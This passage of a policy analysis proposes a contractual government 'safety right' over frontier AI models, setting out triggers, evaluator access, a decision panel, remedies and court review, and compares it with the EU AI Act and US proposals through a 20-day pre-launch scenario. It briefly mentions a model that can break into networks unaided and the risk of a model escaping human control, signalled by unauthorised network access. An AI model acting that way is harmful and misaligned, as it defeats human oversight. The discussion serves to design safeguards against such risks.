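A safety right could include the power to halt releases, as OpenAI's committee has, and be held by people with no financial stake in the company, as in Anthropic's trust. It would also need a clear trigger and a deadline. If a developer accepted the terms below in return for federal land and electricity, the rule against using or releasing a model without clearance could go in the company's charter, as with a golden share. The details of testing and access could go in a contract, which is easier to update.

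| Element | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Covered acts | Once a model crosses a danger threshold, the company and its subsidiaries need clearance to release it, use it outside an isolated test system, copy its weights to a new site, or train it further except to make it safer |
| Trigger | A model crosses a threshold if it scores above the agreed level on a listed test, or if the company does not run the test on time. The company must test large models during training and at least 20 days before release |
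| Access | The company reports a crossing within 24 hours. Government evaluators can then use the model, read the original test records and question staff in private |
| Decision-maker | A panel of three decides by majority. The government appoints one member, the company's trust or foundation appoints another, and those two choose a technical expert as chair |
| Deadline | The panel has 14 days from receiving a complete file. If it does not decide, the hold on the model continues until day 30 and then ends |
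| Remedies | The panel can require more tests or safeguards, limit who may use the model, or forbid the covered acts. It must choose the mildest remedy that deals with the danger |
| Court review | No restriction lasts beyond day 30 unless the government persuades a federal court to extend it |
| Expiry | The right lasts five years. The government can give it up sooner only after 60 days' public notice |

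**Covered acts.** A clause limited to releases would be easy to check and interfere least with research, but it would not have covered the 2026 break-ins. A clause that required clearance for every experiment would overwhelm both sides. The model clause covers work inside the company, but only after a test result raises concern. It exempts safety training because a developer may need to retrain a dangerous model to fix it. Evaluators would have to watch how the company used this exemption, since that training might also make the model more capable.

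A safety right needs a **trigger**, the condition that allows the government to use it. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. An official's judgement can take account of new risks but is easy to abuse. A test result is a more direct measure of danger, provided the government and the developer agree beforehand on the test and the score. Whichever trigger is chosen, its wording must be precise. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies had to report.

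The parties could start with the developer's published thresholds, which would be quicker than writing new ones. But they should specify which version applies, because the developer might later weaken them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework that Not For Private Gain considers narrower than the first, partly because it mostly leaves out models used inside the company. The clause should also list the safeguards each threshold requires. OpenAI classified its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities before its main framework specified any safeguards for that level. For risks without a reliable test, such as a model escaping human control, the parties might have to rely on warning signs like unauthorised network access.

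**Access.** A right to see board papers would cost little and protect trade secrets, but the government would learn only what managers tell the board. At OpenAI, engineers were the first to see signs of the 2026 break-ins, so evaluators need access to the original records and the people who made them. Evaluators who work permanently inside the company would notice more than visitors, though they might become too friendly with its staff. In either case, the contract should bar the government from using what it learns for other purposes.

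The drafters of a safety right would have to choose who decides whether to use it. A government agency could draw on classified information and would answer to elected leaders, but those leaders may also want to use the model, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's. A company committee can act quickly and understands the technology, but its members may be reluctant to overrule colleagues. A mixed panel would be harder for either side to control, but it would be less accountable to voters. A court might also find that the panel exercises government power, and the Constitution would then restrict who could appoint its members. Whatever its form, the panel needs paid technical staff.

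**The default outcome.** As with a golden share, the government's silence could count as consent, which is fairer to the company, or as refusal, which is safer for the public. The model clause instead keeps the hold in place for a limited time, which is reasonable because it applies only to models that have already failed a test. The time should start only once the company has submitted a complete file, or the company could use it up by withholding records. Similarly, the 21-day notices in California's memorandum do not count as filed until they include all the required information.

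**Remedies.** A power to ban a release is simple, but a panel may hesitate to use it when billions of dollars are at stake. Kolter's testimony suggests that smaller steps are used more often, since the committee caused more delays by asking questions than by formally requesting a delay. The panel could first limit a model to vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. The right would still need financial penalties large enough to deter a developer from hiding a test result.

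**Court review.** The law could let the panel's decision stand until the company won in court, which would protect the public during a long case. It could instead make the government go to court if it wants more time. This would make political abuse harder, and it may be legally safer if a court treats the release of a model as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to approve a film or go to court within a short period. The model clause protects the public for 30 days first, unlike a march-in order, which has no effect until appeals are over.

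**Expiry.** A permanent right gives the most protection against a company that waits for a friendlier government. The share held by Anthropic's trust has no end date, and California's memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. But a developer is more likely to accept a limited term, and renewal would force both sides to replace outdated tests. Even a five-year term is long enough for tests to become useless, so the panel should be able to update them every year. Public notice would make it harder for a new administration to give the right away quietly, but could not prevent it from giving the right away.

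### Twenty days before launch

Suppose a test shows that a new model can break into well-protected company networks without human help. The score is above the agreed threshold, and the launch is 20 days away. The table compares the model clause with three other rights. In this example, the golden share covers releases but gives the government no right to information, and the developer uses a patented method that is subject to march-in.

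| Day | Model clause | Golden share | 5% stake | March-in right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company confines the model to an isolated system | Government is unaware | Government is unaware | Government is unaware |
| 1 | Company reports the result | No change | No change | No change |
| 2 | Evaluators receive the complete file | No change | No change | No change |
| 5 | Evaluators get the same result | No change | No change | No change |
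| 10 | Company adds safeguards | Company asks for consent to release | No change | No change |
| 13 | Evaluators get past the safeguards | Officials consider the request without test results | No change | No change |
| 16 | Panel limits access to 20 vetted security companies | Officials consent or refuse | No change | No change |
| 20 | Limited launch | Full launch if officials consented | Full launch | Full launch |
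| 30 | Limit ends unless a court has extended it | Officials have no further say | Government can question the board | Agency may still be waiting for a reply to its first letter |

Under the model clause, the government would go to court soon after day 16. If the judge extended the limit and better safeguards passed a new test on day 40, the full launch would be 20 days late. But if the first safeguards had worked, the panel could have cleared the model by day 16 and the company could have launched on time. A false alarm need not delay a launch if the developer tests early enough.

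A golden share could stop the launch altogether, so it is potentially stronger than the panel's decision. But the officials would have to decide without knowing that the model had crossed a threshold. An experienced official might refuse consent until the company handed over its test results, using the veto to get information that the share gives no right to see, but an official who did not think to ask would probably approve the release. Meanwhile, the company could keep using the model on its own network.

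With a 5% stake, the government might learn of the danger only when the company published a safety report at launch. If it suspected a problem earlier, it could ask to inspect the company's formal papers, but Delaware law gives a company five business days to respond before a shareholder can go to court. The government could not replace the board in time, and probably not at all. A cabinet secretary could call the chief executive, but the government doesn't need a stake for that.

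March-in would be slower still. Even if the agency had sent its first letter on day 0, a decision could take about 300 days, and that decision would not restrict the model.

The model clause depends on the developer testing honestly and reporting the result. If employees hid the score, the government would know no more than it would with a 5% stake. Evaluators inside the company and legal protection for employees who report concealment would make this less likely. The clause would also do nothing about a dangerous ability that the tests did not measure.

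### How direct regulation compares

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). The Act covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and it also applies to the most capable models whose weights anyone can download.

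But the Act does not require approval before release. In the 20-day example, the Commission could demand information and restrict the model if it learned of the danger, but the failed test would not automatically delay the launch. The Act also applies less clearly inside a company. In October The Next Web reported, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers think a research exemption puts the companies' testing outside the law.

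In the United States, the June 2026 executive order created only voluntary previews. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint from the same day, proposes compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the models and could recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. In the example, the developer would have to publish the evaluation's findings and explain its response, but it could still launch on day 20.

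OpenAI has a reasonable argument for starting cautiously, because CAISI would need more staff, money and secure computers before it could review every frontier model. But as Khan points out, the deadline makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up. The blueprint would also override state safety laws, and Khan warns that if Congress did that before CAISI was ready, the existing rules would disappear before the new ones worked.

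Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposes stronger powers, including authority to block dangerous releases. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, goes further. It proposes outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike the model clause, these powers would need an act of Congress. In the example, such a law could stop the model's training as well as its launch, depending on how Congress wrote it.

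### What a contract could add

A government may be able to negotiate a contract faster than it can pass a law, especially when a company urgently needs something from it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, five years before it gained these powers over general-purpose models. But negotiations can also be slow. Delaware's review of OpenAI's plans took more than a year.

Consent also makes a testing rule harder for a developer to challenge in court, as long as the government did not demand that the developer give up a constitutional right. A developer can agree to inspections and limits on internal use that no current law requires. An agency can negotiate these terms without waiting for Congress to regulate AI, but it still needs legal authority for the lease, loan or investment it offers in return.

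A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so if one developer delayed a model, a competitor that had not signed could launch something similar and take its customers. Mowshowitz finds this argument about slowing down in Anthropic's listing documents. The company would accept evaluators inside its offices even if no other developer did, but it wants the other restrictions to apply to the whole industry. A government could offer the same contract to every leading developer and make the restrictions take effect only when all of them had signed. Signing would then put a company at less of a disadvantage, but any one company could block the restrictions by refusing to sign.

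Foreign companies and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to reach. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), asks whether competition from less restricted Chinese open models will lead American developers to reconsider their safeguards. The model clause could stop only the company that signed it from publishing its weights. A national law could forbid domestic companies from hosting or selling a dangerous foreign model, though people could still run copies they had already downloaded.
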